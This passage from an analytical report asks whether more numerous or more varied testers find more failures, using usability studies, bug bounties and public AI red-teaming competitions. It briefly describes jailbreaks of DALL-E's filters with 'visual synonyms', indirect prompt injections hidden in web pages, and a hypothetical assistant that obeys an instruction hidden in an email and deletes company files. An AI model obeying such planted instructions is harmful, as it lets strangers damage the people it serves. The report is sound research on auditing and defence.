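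The newcomers would not have to improve much to change this. If they found each of the 40 conversational failures with probability 0.03 instead of 0.02, and were still just as bad at security, they would add as much as five more specialists. With a probability of 0.1, the mixed team would find about 77 failures, ten more than an all-specialist team of the same size, although each newcomer alone would find only about five. This is because about 38 failures remain after five specialists have finished, and 36 of them are conversational. How much the newcomers add then depends mainly on how good they are at finding those 36, and their overall record is a poor guide to that.

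The size of these gaps depends on how likely each group is to find the other's failures. If specialists and counsellors each found the other's failures with probability 0.1, ten specialists would find 86 failures and five of each would find 98, a gain of 12 instead of 30. The argument for different challengers is strongest when the existing ones have almost no chance of finding some of the failures.

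### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals. By diversity they meant differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. These are not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*.

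Their argument relies partly on a simulation of 2,000 points arranged in a ring, each with a random height that represents the quality of an answer. A solver is a computer procedure with three step sizes, such as 12, 4 and 5. It tries each step in turn, moves if the new point is higher, and stops when none of its steps leads to a higher point. In a team, the next solver continues from there, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher point.

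Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times with teams of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The random team reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for the nine best individuals, and did better in 97.6% of the runs. The best individuals tended to have similar step sizes. On one ring, for example, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, so combining them gave the team few new places to look.

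Hong and Page also offered a theorem, and Page later wrote that its conclusion was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the theorem's conditions. The possible answers are a, b, c and d, and d is the best. One solver can improve a to b and c to d, but gets stuck at b. Another can only improve b to c. Starting at a, two copies of the first solver stop at b, but the two different solvers can reach d by taking turns, going from a to b to c to d.

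The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails, that one is the best on average, and that whenever the team hasn't reached the best answer, some solver in the pool can improve on its current one. It also assumes an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the conclusion then follows almost immediately. Suppose the pool contains six equally common types of solver. If you pick 50 solvers at random, you will almost certainly get all six types, and together they will always reach the best answer. If you pick 10,000 at random and keep the best 50, you will almost certainly get 50 copies of the best solver, which will all get stuck in the same place. Thompson also found that the theorem as Hong and Page stated it was false, because it needed the further condition that no two answers are equally good.

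Thompson is right that this is very little help in deciding whom to hire. Two of the assumptions are particularly doubtful for an audit. One is that a second copy of a solver adds nothing, but a second security specialist may well find something the first missed. The other is that the pool always contains somebody who can make progress, but a chatbot may have failures in a language that none of the available challengers speaks. Romaniega shows that different assumptions, including no copies, lead to a theorem in which ability beats diversity. He still regards diversity as one important factor among several.

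The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so it needs separate assessment. Thompson argued that the random teams won because they were random. The teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But that measure compares step sizes position by position, so solvers with steps of (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they use the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams to cover as many different step sizes as possible, and these did significantly better than random ones. This is good evidence against Thompson's explanation. Diversity helped when it gave the team more step sizes to try, much as the counsellors helped by finding failures that the specialists were likely to miss.

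Grim and colleagues had a different objection, about the "best" individuals. The heights in the original simulation are random, so a solver that does well on one ring does so by luck and is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. An expert should be able to solve new problems of the same kind, so Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother by setting random heights only at some points and drawing straight lines between them. They called the average distance between those points the smoothing factor.

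On smoother rings, the same solvers tended to do well repeatedly. Once the smoothing factor passed 4, teams of the best individuals slightly outscored random teams, for example by 0.760 to 0.756 out of 1 at a factor of 6. Random teams regained the lead when solvers could use a wider range of steps. At a smoothing factor of 8, this happened when the largest possible step rose from 12 to 24.

If skill at testing one AI model carries over to the next, a good record is a reason to hire someone, though a less decisive one when there are many different ways to search. We can't tell from the simulations where AI audits fall between these cases. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Experiments with people have also had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa)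 in Group Decision Making?* reports that one research team confirmed the prediction that diversity beats ability when participants guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same participants tackled an abstract statistical problem.

Who adds more also depends on the size of the team. Grim and colleagues compared teams of three, six and nine, and found that teams of the best individuals did better at smaller sizes, while teams of random solvers did better at larger ones. The chatbot example shows a similar pattern. A newcomer who finds conversational failures with probability 0.1 and security failures with probability 0.02 would add between four and five failures to a team of one specialist, while another specialist would add about 16. On a team of five specialists, the newcomer would add nearly four, and another specialist fewer than two.

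## Do larger groups of testers find more failures in practice?

Software companies have to pay for each tester, so they have long had reason to ask how much one more adds. Some of the best records of this come from usability testing, in which companies look for features of a product that confuse people or slow them down. They either watch people try to use the product or ask several evaluators to review it separately and list whatever departs from accepted principles of good design.

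In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) analysed 11 usability studies of products such as a word processor, a calendar and a telephone banking system. For each product, they calculated how many different problems one tester found on average, how many two testers found between them, and so on, up to 15 testers in most cases. The share of problems found by n testers closely followed the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is one tester's chance of finding an average problem. The average value of p was 0.31, at which five testers find about 84% of the problems and ten find about 98%.

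Some products differ widely from the average. For an office suite with a spreadsheet, a word processor and other programs, p was 0.12, at which five testers find 47% of the problems and 15 find 85%. In the study itself, 15 users ran into 145 problems, and only one user encountered 76 of them. On average, the last of the 15 users therefore added about five new problems (76/15). A chatbot that can discuss almost anything and operate other software is more like the office suite than the calendar, so its developer should probably expect to need more testers than an average product would.

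The testers' expertise also matters. Three groups evaluated the banking system, which had 16 known problems. The average non-specialist found 22% of them, the average usability specialist 41%, and the average person with expertise in both usability and this type of system 60%. On the curves that Nielsen and Landauer fitted to these results, two people with both kinds of expertise would find about 13 problems, while 15 non-specialists would find fewer than 12. The non-specialists' curve levels off at around 12, which suggests that they had very little chance of finding the rest.

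Nielsen and Landauer also estimated how many evaluators a company should pay for. In a medium-sized project, four gave the most benefit per dollar, but hiring as many as 16 was worthwhile because each additional evaluator still saved more than they cost. The number worth paying for depends on how much harm a missed problem does. A confusing menu wastes people's time, whereas a missed failure in an AI system might help somebody build a weapon. An AI developer could therefore reasonably keep hiring challengers long after most of them had stopped finding anything.

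### Are five users enough?

Nielsen later recommended testing with five users at a time, because at the average value of p they would find about 85% of the problems. He meant several rounds of five, with improvements to the product between rounds, but many people in the industry thought he meant that five users were enough.

*Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. A company normally hires one group and can't tell whether it got a good one. Extra testers therefore reduce the risk of a poor result, even if they add little to the average result.

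Calculating percentages like these also requires knowing how many problems there are. If all 60 users missed some problems, every group found a smaller share than it seemed to. In one case, 17 separate inspections found 88 problems, but 41 of those were found only once, so many more probably remained undiscovered. The simple curve implies that finding 80% of the problems would take 11 inspections. Allowing for undiscovered problems raises this to 16, and also allowing for some problems being harder to find than others raises it to 56.

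That last model estimates that 74 problems remained undiscovered, which means the 17 inspections had found only a little over half. But the 90% confidence interval for the number of inspections needed runs from 37 to 165, so even after 17 inspections no one could say with any precision how many more it would take. An auditor who tests an AI model with a handful of people probably can't know what share of its failures they found.

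### When separate teams test the same product

Companies often hire whole teams of testers, whose findings overlap little. Nine organisations separately tested the usability of Microsoft's Hotmail website and reported 310 different problems. Only two problems appeared in six or more of the organisations' reports, while 232 (75%) appeared in just one. The ninth organisation added about 26 problems on average, by the same calculation as for the office suite.

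In a later comparison, 17 professional teams evaluated the website of a New York hotel. Nine teams watched users and eight relied on expert review. Together they reported 340 issues, but only one team reported each of 205 of these. The researchers classed 61 of the 205 as serious or critical. On average, each team therefore added about 12 issues that the other 16 had not reported, including three or four serious or critical ones.

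This seems to be strong evidence for hiring more teams, but some of the disagreement may have been about what counts as a problem. If only one team reports that a button is hard to find, the other 16 may have missed a real problem, or they may have noticed the button and thought it was fine. Neither comparison started with a list of real problems to check the reports against. AI audits have the same difficulty when looking for bias or bad advice, though less so when looking for a working attack.

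The extra teams also differed in their methods and resources, so number and variety increased together. The choice of tasks seems to explain only a little of the disagreement over Hotmail, since around 70% of the findings were unique even on the tasks that most or all of the organisations used. On the hotel website, however, among the nine teams that watched users, those that set more tasks tended to find a larger share of the problems. The number of users had no significant correlation with the share found, though nine teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, it makes sense that five people who book a room, cancel it and ask for a refund would find more problems than ten who all just try to book a room.

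Security flaws are easier to verify than usability problems. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No single developer found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective, which would make it hard to pick the best reviewer in advance. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A larger group would probably produce more false alarms as well as more real findings, and someone would have to check them all.

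### Bug bounties

Bug bounties involve much larger crowds. Many companies offer them to security researchers through a website called HackerOne. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on the site, using the dates and amounts of the rewards they had paid. Across programmes, the number of bugs rose with the number of researchers like this:

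bugs found ∝ (number of researchers)^1.10

With an exponent of 1.10, a programme with twice as many researchers had 2^1.10, or about 2.14, times as many bugs. An exponent of 1 would mean twice as many. The average researcher in the larger programme found about 7% more, whereas in the usability studies each new person added less. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each newcomer sets off a cascade of discoveries because everyone brings a unique combination of skills and mindset, and can find bugs that others may miss.

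But the 35 programmes cover different software, and companies with more software to attack may have had both more bugs and more researchers. Suppose each researcher finds each bug in a company's software with probability 0.05. A small company has 50 bugs and attracts ten researchers, who find about 20. A large company has 253 bugs and attracts 100 researchers, who find about 252. Ten times as many researchers find 12.5 times as many bugs, which gives an exponent of 1.10. Yet the first 50 researchers at the large company would find about 234 bugs, so the other 50 add only about 18.

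Maillart and colleagues' own regression gives some support to this explanation. More popular companies, as measured by web traffic, received more reports a month, as did companies that paid higher average bounties. Popularity and higher bounties could each attract more researchers, and popular companies may well have more software to examine.

Maillart and colleagues' count of researchers also probably leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing, or found only what somebody else had already reported. They refer to the number "enrolled" in a programme but don't define this, and the data they describe consist of rewards. If 1,000 people examine a website and 100 earn a reward, the programme looks as if it had 100 researchers, all of them successful.

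The study counts only researchers who found at least one bug, which makes diminishing returns hard to see. If a company attracted another 1,000 people and ten of them found one bug each, the data would show ten new researchers and ten new bugs. The study shows that programmes that rewarded more people paid for more bugs, but it can't show how many bugs a company gains by inviting another 100 people to look.

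### Why people stop finding bugs

The number of bugs each researcher found in a programme better shows why crowds might be useful. Most of the researchers who found any bugs found only a few. Among the more successful, the share who found more than x bugs fell roughly as x^−1.63, so about a third as many found more than 20 as found more than 10. The distribution also had an upper limit, which Maillart and colleagues give as about 40 bugs in the text but about 400 in a figure caption. They conclude that no single researcher can find most of the bugs in a programme.

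They attribute this to people running out of ideas, since skills and mindset are hard to change. Within one programme, finding a first bug was about 70 times as common as finding a tenth, but when they followed the same researchers across all 35 programmes, it was only 11 times as common. The researchers could evidently find more bugs when they moved to different software.

Some researchers may have moved to other programmes for the money, before they ran out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues calculate that, within one programme, the chance of finding another bug falls faster than the total reward rises, so it pays to try a new one. For every new programme launched in a month, existing ones each received about 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports that month. If researchers had identical skills but left once the easy bugs were gone, each would still find only a few, and a company would still need many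 researchers. The pattern therefore supports having a larger crowd, or at least a changing one, but doesn't show that its members need to differ.

Discoveries also slowed after a programme opened. Across the 35 programmes, the weekly number fell roughly as t^−0.40, where t is the number of weeks since launch. At that rate, a programme receives a quarter as many reports in week 32 as in week 1. But discoveries in Twitter's programme stayed almost constant, and those in the programme of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

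For *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson looked at HackerOne again in December 2018 and January 2019. They plotted reports over the lifetime of six programmes and found that the rate stayed fairly constant after an initial period. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a curve like t^−0.40 falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Between weeks 50 and 100 it drops by only 24%, which would be hard to notice on a graph of cumulative reports. Companies also keep changing their software, which creates new bugs.

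A falling discovery rate can mean that few bugs are left or that few people are still looking. Reward data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the hours people spent searching. Atefi and colleagues found little overlap between browser bug reports, which suggests that Chromium and Firefox, at least, were not running out of flaws.

Walshe and Simpson report that the 100 researchers with the highest reputation on HackerOne had submitted more than half of the vulnerabilities (40,690 of almost 72,000), and that the top five alone had submitted almost 10%. These totals cover many programmes, so they don't contradict the finding that each person usually reports only a few bugs per programme.

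When ability is this uneven, a large group can help simply because it is more likely to include someone exceptional. If one researcher in 100 is exceptional, a random group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one, while a random group of 200 has an 87% chance. This is a good reason to open the invitation to everyone if a company doesn't know who the best researchers are. If it does know, it may do better to invite five of them and avoid checking reports from the other 195.

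### Public competitions to break AI systems

In autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled in a public red-teaming exercise run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. Participants tested three language models in set scenarios, trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

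Humane Intelligence then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a smaller exercise at a security conference that October, where two teams tested AI office software submitted by four companies. Organisers can deal with uneven ability in this way, using a large group to find out whom to invite back.

Maillart and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, that bounty programmes focus on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping people who have already done well. The two approaches are compatible if successful testers move on to a different system, as they did here. People who have run out of ideas for attacking a travel adviser may still have plenty for attacking office software. Some of the 30 may also have scored well by luck, and would then do less well the second time.

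Kennedy and colleagues argue that these exercises can produce meaningful results and that a broad public supplies a diverse red team. They may be right, but they don't report the number of valid failures or the hours people spent. Without those figures, we can't tell whether 457 people found more than 50 would have, or whether the best 30 found more per hour than the original crowd.

Gray Swan, which runs online red-teaming competitions, has organised several with larger rewards and more capable targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which security researchers from around the world competed for money to break AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on someone's behalf. They tried to get the agents to produce misinformation, malicious code and violent or unlawful content, among other things, and a live leaderboard tracked the results.

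*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another competition, and is more useful here because it reports the number of participants as well as the number of attacks. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an agent reads while doing its job, such as a web page. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies sponsored the competition. Over two weeks, in its main part, 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers, trying to cause 37 kinds of harmful behaviour.

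| What the participants did | Total | Average per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with an agent | 271,588 | 585 |
| Attacks submitted for judging | 67,634 | 146 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 | 19 |

About 13% of the submitted attacks succeeded, or 3% of all chats. Participants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit, so they could hold back attacks that had obviously failed, learn from the response and try again. Neither figure is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen attack would work. The average of 19 successes may also mislead if a few people were responsible for most of them, as on HackerOne.

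The 8,648 successful attacks could represent far fewer weaknesses. The organisers removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text exactly matched that of another attack on the same model with the same goal. An attack therefore counted as new if it changed a single character or used the same text on a second model. If every model faced every goal, there were 13 × 37 = 481 combinations. Nobody is likely to have succeeded in all 481, but if ten people had, each with a slightly different wording of the same trick, they would have produced 4,810 successful attacks, more than half of the total.

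The set goals also limited what a larger crowd could achieve. More participants could find more ways to produce the 37 target behaviours, but they had no reason to look for others. In an open-ended audit, a newcomer may notice a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. A competition with fixed goals is better for checking whether a known danger is still possible, and a larger crowd makes that check more reliable. If 464 people spend two weeks trying to make a model delete someone's files and none succeeds, the developer has better evidence that the model resists such attempts than if ten people had tried.

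Bengio and colleagues mention an event with over 60,000 successful attacks, about seven times as many as this one produced. Comparing such totals doesn't isolate the effect of crowd size, because competitions also differ in their prizes, length, models, goals and definition of success, any of which could affect the count. Large prizes probably attract more people and persuade each of them to work longer, and a larger crowd is usually more varied.

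The competitions have since become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer that has taken part, lists rounds of the prompt-injection competition in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection also co-sponsors a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against AI agents in the form companies sell them. Reflection calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, though as a co-sponsor it may be biased.

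Repeated rounds of testing could show whether new participants keep finding weaknesses that earlier participants missed. This would work best if some models stayed the same between rounds. If every model changes, a drop in successful attacks might mean that developers have improved their defences, that the remaining weaknesses are harder to find, or that the best attackers didn't enter.

The organisers could also study a single round by drawing random groups of 10, 50 and 200 from the 464 participants, much as *Beyond the five-user assumption* did with its 60 users, and counting the distinct weaknesses each group found. Someone would first have to sort thousands of attacks by the weakness they exploit, which would take time and some difficult judgements. But the results would show whether the last hundred participants had found anything new. The organisers could then compare groups of the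 same size, some whose members attacked in similar ways and others whose members attacked in different ways, to begin to separate the effect of diversity from that of number.

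## Does it help when challengers differ in skills and methods?

Software security offers more direct comparisons of methods than the AI competitions do, because researchers have run several techniques on the same program and checked which flaws each one found. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, studied three systems that store patients' medical records. They compared four techniques:

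- Exploratory testing: a person uses the running program and tries whatever attacks come to mind.
- Scripted testing: a person writes a list of test cases and then works through it.
- Attack scanning: a tool sends the running program large numbers of malformed inputs.
- Code scanning: a tool searches the source code for patterns that often indicate a flaw.

No technique found every type of flaw. Scripted testing found the most design flaws, such as a failure to ask for a password where one is needed. Code scanning found the most implementation bugs, which are mistakes in the code itself. Austin and colleagues recommend using at least these two. In a later talk, *Detecting the 1%*, Williams (2020) added that very few individual flaws were found by more than one technique.

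In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system used in many countries. It has almost four million lines of code, about eight times as many as the largest of the earlier systems. Williams took part in both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent check.

| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws that no other technique found | Flaws per hour (student teams) |
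|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Scripted testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Attack scanning | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Code scanning | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The four techniques found 1,033 different flaws, and only 30 of these were found by more than one technique. The more severe flaws also overlapped little. The figures in that column add up to 356, but there were 329 different severe flaws, so at most 27 were found by more than one technique and at least 92% by only one.

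### What each technique found alone

The other techniques found only one of the 823 flaws that code scanning found. The 62 students who did the exploratory testing missed nearly all of these flaws, so another 62 students would probably have found few of them. This is good evidence that a different method can add more than extra people using the same one. However, the code scanners could read the source code, while the other techniques used only the running program, which partly explains the difference.

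Many of the flaws that only code scanning found were minor, but this depends on how severity is judged. The code scanners gave a high rating to 233 functions that didn't sufficiently restrict the requests they accepted. An attack scanner rated a similar problem as low, and Elder and colleagues classed all 233 as less severe. If they had kept the code scanners' rating, code scanning would have produced about 375 severe flaws, more than twice as many as exploratory testing.

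The techniques also found different types of flaw. Exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws, in which a program treats something a user types as a command. For example, a tester might enter a short script in a patient's intake form and find that it runs when someone opens the patient's record. Code scanning found 56 places where the program could leave a database connection or other resource open, all of which the other techniques missed. Only manual testers found failures in security logging, nine through exploratory testing and three others through scripted testing.

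Scripted testing found few flaws overall, but it found the widest range of types. Elder and colleagues sorted the flaws using a standard list of ten types of web security risk, nine of which their techniques could have found. Scripted testing found at least one flaw of each of the nine types, while each of the other techniques found flaws of seven types. A written list of tests makes people check things they might not have thought of, such as whether the program rejects common passwords.

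Two challengers who use the same type of method may still find different flaws. Elder and colleagues ran two code scanners, which found 598 and 235 flaws, with only ten flaws in common. One scanner found 58 injection flaws and the other found none. Because tools or people of the same type may search for different things, a developer choosing between them should ask what each can detect.

The capture-recapture formula would be useless here because the overlap is so small. Code scanning found 823 flaws, the other three techniques together found 211, and only one flaw was in both sets, so the formula would estimate that OpenMRS had 823 × 211 / 1, or about 174,000, flaws. The low overlap shows that the methods find different flaws, but it is little help in estimating how many remain.

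### How much time each technique takes

The rates in the table come from 12 teams of students in a graduate course in software security. At those rates, a flaw took about 27 minutes to find with exploratory testing, 51 minutes with code scanning, 87 with scripted testing and 109 with attack scanning. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

The researchers found an estimated 18 to 32 flaws an hour by code scanning, a much faster rate than the students'. The students' assignment may have slowed them down, because it also required them to identify at least five false alarms from the scanners.

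Austin and colleagues had ranked the techniques very differently. Attack scanning found 22 flaws an hour on one system and 71 on another, while exploratory testing never found more than 0.4 an hour. They counted only the time spent reviewing possible flaws, not the time spent setting up the tools, which makes scanning look faster than it was.

Elder and colleagues suspect that much of the difference between the two studies' attack-scanning results came from how each counted flaws. Their attack scanners produced 787 correct alerts for only 23 different flaws, or about 34 alerts per flaw. The earlier study seems to have counted every correct alert as a flaw. At 34 alerts per flaw, its rate of 71 flaws an hour would fall to about two.

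The high total for exploratory testing is harder to explain. The students did it at the end of the course, when they already knew OpenMRS and had learned a good deal about security, which may have helped. The total is also partly due to the number of testers, because 62 students each spent three hours on it, while a team of five researchers did most of the work on the other techniques.

The students submitted 484 reports, which the researchers reduced to 185 different flaws by removing duplicates, false alarms and reports they couldn't reproduce. The students spent 186 hours, so they found about one flaw per hour, less than half the rate in the table. A large group whose members use the same technique will therefore find fewer flaws per hour than the rate for an individual or a small team suggests.

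A new technique can also produce many false alerts that someone has to check. In the earlier study, a code scanner produced 2,315 alerts for one system, and 2,265 of them were false. The code scanners Elder and colleagues used did much better, with 98% of their alerts correct, but one of their attack scanners produced 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false. Almost all of those false alerts came from a single rule that didn't suit OpenMRS, so switching it off would have avoided most of the checking.

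### Do security specialists search differently from software testers?

Daniel Votipka and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 people who look for software flaws, either as testers before release or as hackers afterwards. The two groups described similar processes but got different results, mostly because their experience differed in breadth.

According to Elder and colleagues' summary of this research, exploratory testers first learn how a system works, then explore it, and then recognise that something they have seen is a vulnerability. Someone who has encountered a wider range of flaws has more ideas about what to try and is more likely to recognise a flaw. Two people could therefore follow the same steps and find different vulnerabilities.

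This finding comes from a small set of interviews, and people may not describe their own methods accurately. But if it is right, a job title is a poor guide to how much a challenger will add, and it would be more useful to ask which kinds of system they have tested and which kinds of failure they have found. A developer could also give its own testers wider experience, and might then need outsiders for less.

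In Elder and colleagues' study, at least four of the 12 student teams whose written comparisons the researchers analysed mentioned that exploratory testing depends on knowing the particular system. A specialist who is new to a product may therefore need time to learn it before finding much.

### Experts and generalists in AI red teaming

AI developers often recruit subject experts for red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues report that scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how the models handled questions about laboratory safety. Ahmad and colleagues also value outsiders' knowledge of law, medicine and regional politics.

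These are plausible reasons to hire experts, but they don't show what the experts found that other people would have missed. Some important discoveries may not need a specialist. Red teamers working on DALL-E found that they could get past its defences against sexually explicit images with "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of harmless things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. A chemist is probably no more likely to think of a visual synonym than other imaginative people are.

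Few studies seem to have given experts and generalists the same AI system and the same amount of time and compared their findings. The closest comparison is Nielsen and Landauer's usability study of a telephone banking system, in which specialists found far more of the problems than non-specialists. That result may not apply to AI, because getting a model to misbehave and recognising that it has done so can require different skills.

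Suppose a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. A generalist who is good at manipulating chatbots gets it to produce 60% of its dangerous answers but recognises only 20% of those as dangerous, and so finds 12% of the failures. A doctor gets it to produce only 25% but recognises 90% of those, and so finds about 23%. If they work separately and their successes are independent, together they find about 32%:

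share found separately = 1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.225) ≈ 0.32

Now suppose the doctor also reads the generalist's conversations. Between them, they get the model to produce 70% of its dangerous answers, and the doctor recognises 90% of those:

share found together = (1 − 0.4 × 0.75) × 0.9 = 0.63

These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever a harmful answer looks harmless to a layperson. If only reports were counted, the doctor would have nearly twice as many findings as the generalist, even though the generalist obtained many more of the dangerous answers. A useful trial would therefore record both the answers each person obtained and the ones they reported.

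### Should AI red teams and cyber red teams merge?

AI products also combine a model with ordinary software, and different groups of specialists usually test the two parts. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that these groups should work together. They draw on an earlier review of 69 papers about cyber red teaming and 99 about AI red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software.

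Sinha and colleagues argue that a real attacker will exploit whichever is easier, the model or the software around it. A company that tests only one may leave the other easy to attack.

They also explain why cyber red teams need skills specific to AI. A model can fail in ways its developers didn't predict, and the cause is often hard to find. A small code change can often fix a conventional flaw, but many weaknesses in AI have no known fix. For instance, researchers have studied how to fool image classifiers for over a decade and have made little progress in preventing it. A cyber red team that finds such a weakness may have to recommend limiting what the model can do or adding other defences around it.

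AI models can cause harms that cybersecurity teams don't usually consider, such as damage to a user's mental health. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about these harms, and chemists or virologists about the risk that a model helps someone make weapons. Cybersecurity teams can offer AI red teams established tools, rules about what testers may do, and procedures for disclosing flaws.

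Some people think this would impose the wrong structure on AI red teaming while the technology is changing quickly, and would prefer separate bug bounties and disclosure centres for AI. Sinha and colleagues reply that components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. For example, a company's AI assistant might occasionally obey an instruction hidden in an email, and the company's file server might let the assistant delete anything. Someone testing only the assistant could treat the first problem as a nuisance, and someone testing only the server could consider the second acceptable for a trusted program. Together, the two problems would let a stranger delete the company's files by sending an email.

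This is a strong argument for having some people look at the whole system, but a weaker one for merging the two professions. The review covers what red teams published, which may differ from what they did, and it doesn't compare how many failures merged and separate teams found. Two specialist teams that share their findings might do as well as one merged team while keeping their own search methods.

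### Why a diverse team isn't the same as a diverse set of findings

Many studies have tested whether diverse teams perform better. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) combined earlier studies and found that teams with more job-related diversity, such as differences in expertise, tended to perform somewhat better. Demographic diversity had no significant relationship with performance. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich et al., 2024), a larger analysis whose plan was reviewed before the results were known, found that both kinds of diversity were associated with better performance on average, but only very slightly.

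These studies are about teams that work together on a shared task, so their findings may not apply to auditors who work separately. A team can perform worse after adding a useful member because its members may misunderstand one another, argue, or spend so long coordinating that they get less done. If auditors work separately and pool their lists of suspected failures, adding an auditor can't shorten the pooled list, although it may add false alarms as well as real failures.

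A team also has to agree on an output, such as a decision or a design, and may drop an idea that only one member supports. In an audit, that idea could be the most valuable finding. Suppose four auditors had examined OpenMRS, each using one of the four techniques, and agreed to report only flaws that at least two of them found. They would have reported 30 flaws and left out 1,003.

The weak average relationship between diversity and team performance is therefore consistent with the large gains from combining techniques. That weak relationship is more relevant to the later stages of an audit, when people have to agree on which findings are serious and what to do about them.

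Working separately also has drawbacks. The generalist and the doctor found far more when the doctor could read the generalist's conversations, and someone had to know about both weaknesses to notice the danger from the email. How people divide the work may also matter. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, which describes an assembly-line process for finding software flaws, reports evidence that teams are more effective when they search broadly before going into depth.

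An auditor could get some of the benefits of both separate and joint searches by having challengers first search alone and submit their lists, then share their records and search again together. The first stage would preserve findings that a group might have persuaded someone to drop. The second could let specialists recognise failures in one another's results and combine weaknesses that seemed minor on their own.

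## Does it help when challengers differ in language, culture or identity?

A challenger's background can change what she tries in an audit and how she judges the results. Someone who speaks Khmer can question a chatbot in Khmer, and someone of a particular religion may be offended by an image that most people consider harmless. If people of different backgrounds try different things, a developer should recruit them as testers. If they mainly judge the same outputs differently, the developer could keep its existing testers and ask a wider range of people to review the outputs.

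### Judging the same output

Judging is easier to study than searching, because researchers can show everyone the same outputs. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the US to rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers from several ethnic and age groups, and later excluded 19 people whose work looked careless, leaving 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. The researchers counted a yes to any question as a rating of unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

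Members of the same ethnic group often disagreed with each other, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters scored highest on a standard measure of agreement between raters, but White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study of images, called DIVE. In the main analysis, 637 people rated 1,000 images along with the prompts that produced them. The raters came in similar numbers from 30 groups, each defined by gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. They scored each image from 1 to 5 for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

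The average differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen woman's score was higher than a randomly chosen man's about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was about 57% for Black raters compared with white raters, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gaps narrowed, with figures of 53% or less, when raters estimated how harmful others would find the image.

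Individuals differed much more. Overall agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters, so people would probably agree more about ordinary outputs. The most cohesive group was Black raters aged 18 to 27, who agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as with everyone else. If their agreement with everyone else was about 0.24, their agreement with one another was about 0.33, which is still low. A developer that adds one young Black rater to its panel therefore can't assume that this person's opinion represents the group's.

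Small average differences can still change some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five, a typical size for this work, and compared panels drawn from one ethnic group with panels drawn from everyone else. For South Asian, Latino and Black raters, they found 24 to 28 images, about 5% or 6% of the study's 450 bias images, that the group's panel would probably flag and the other panel would probably pass.

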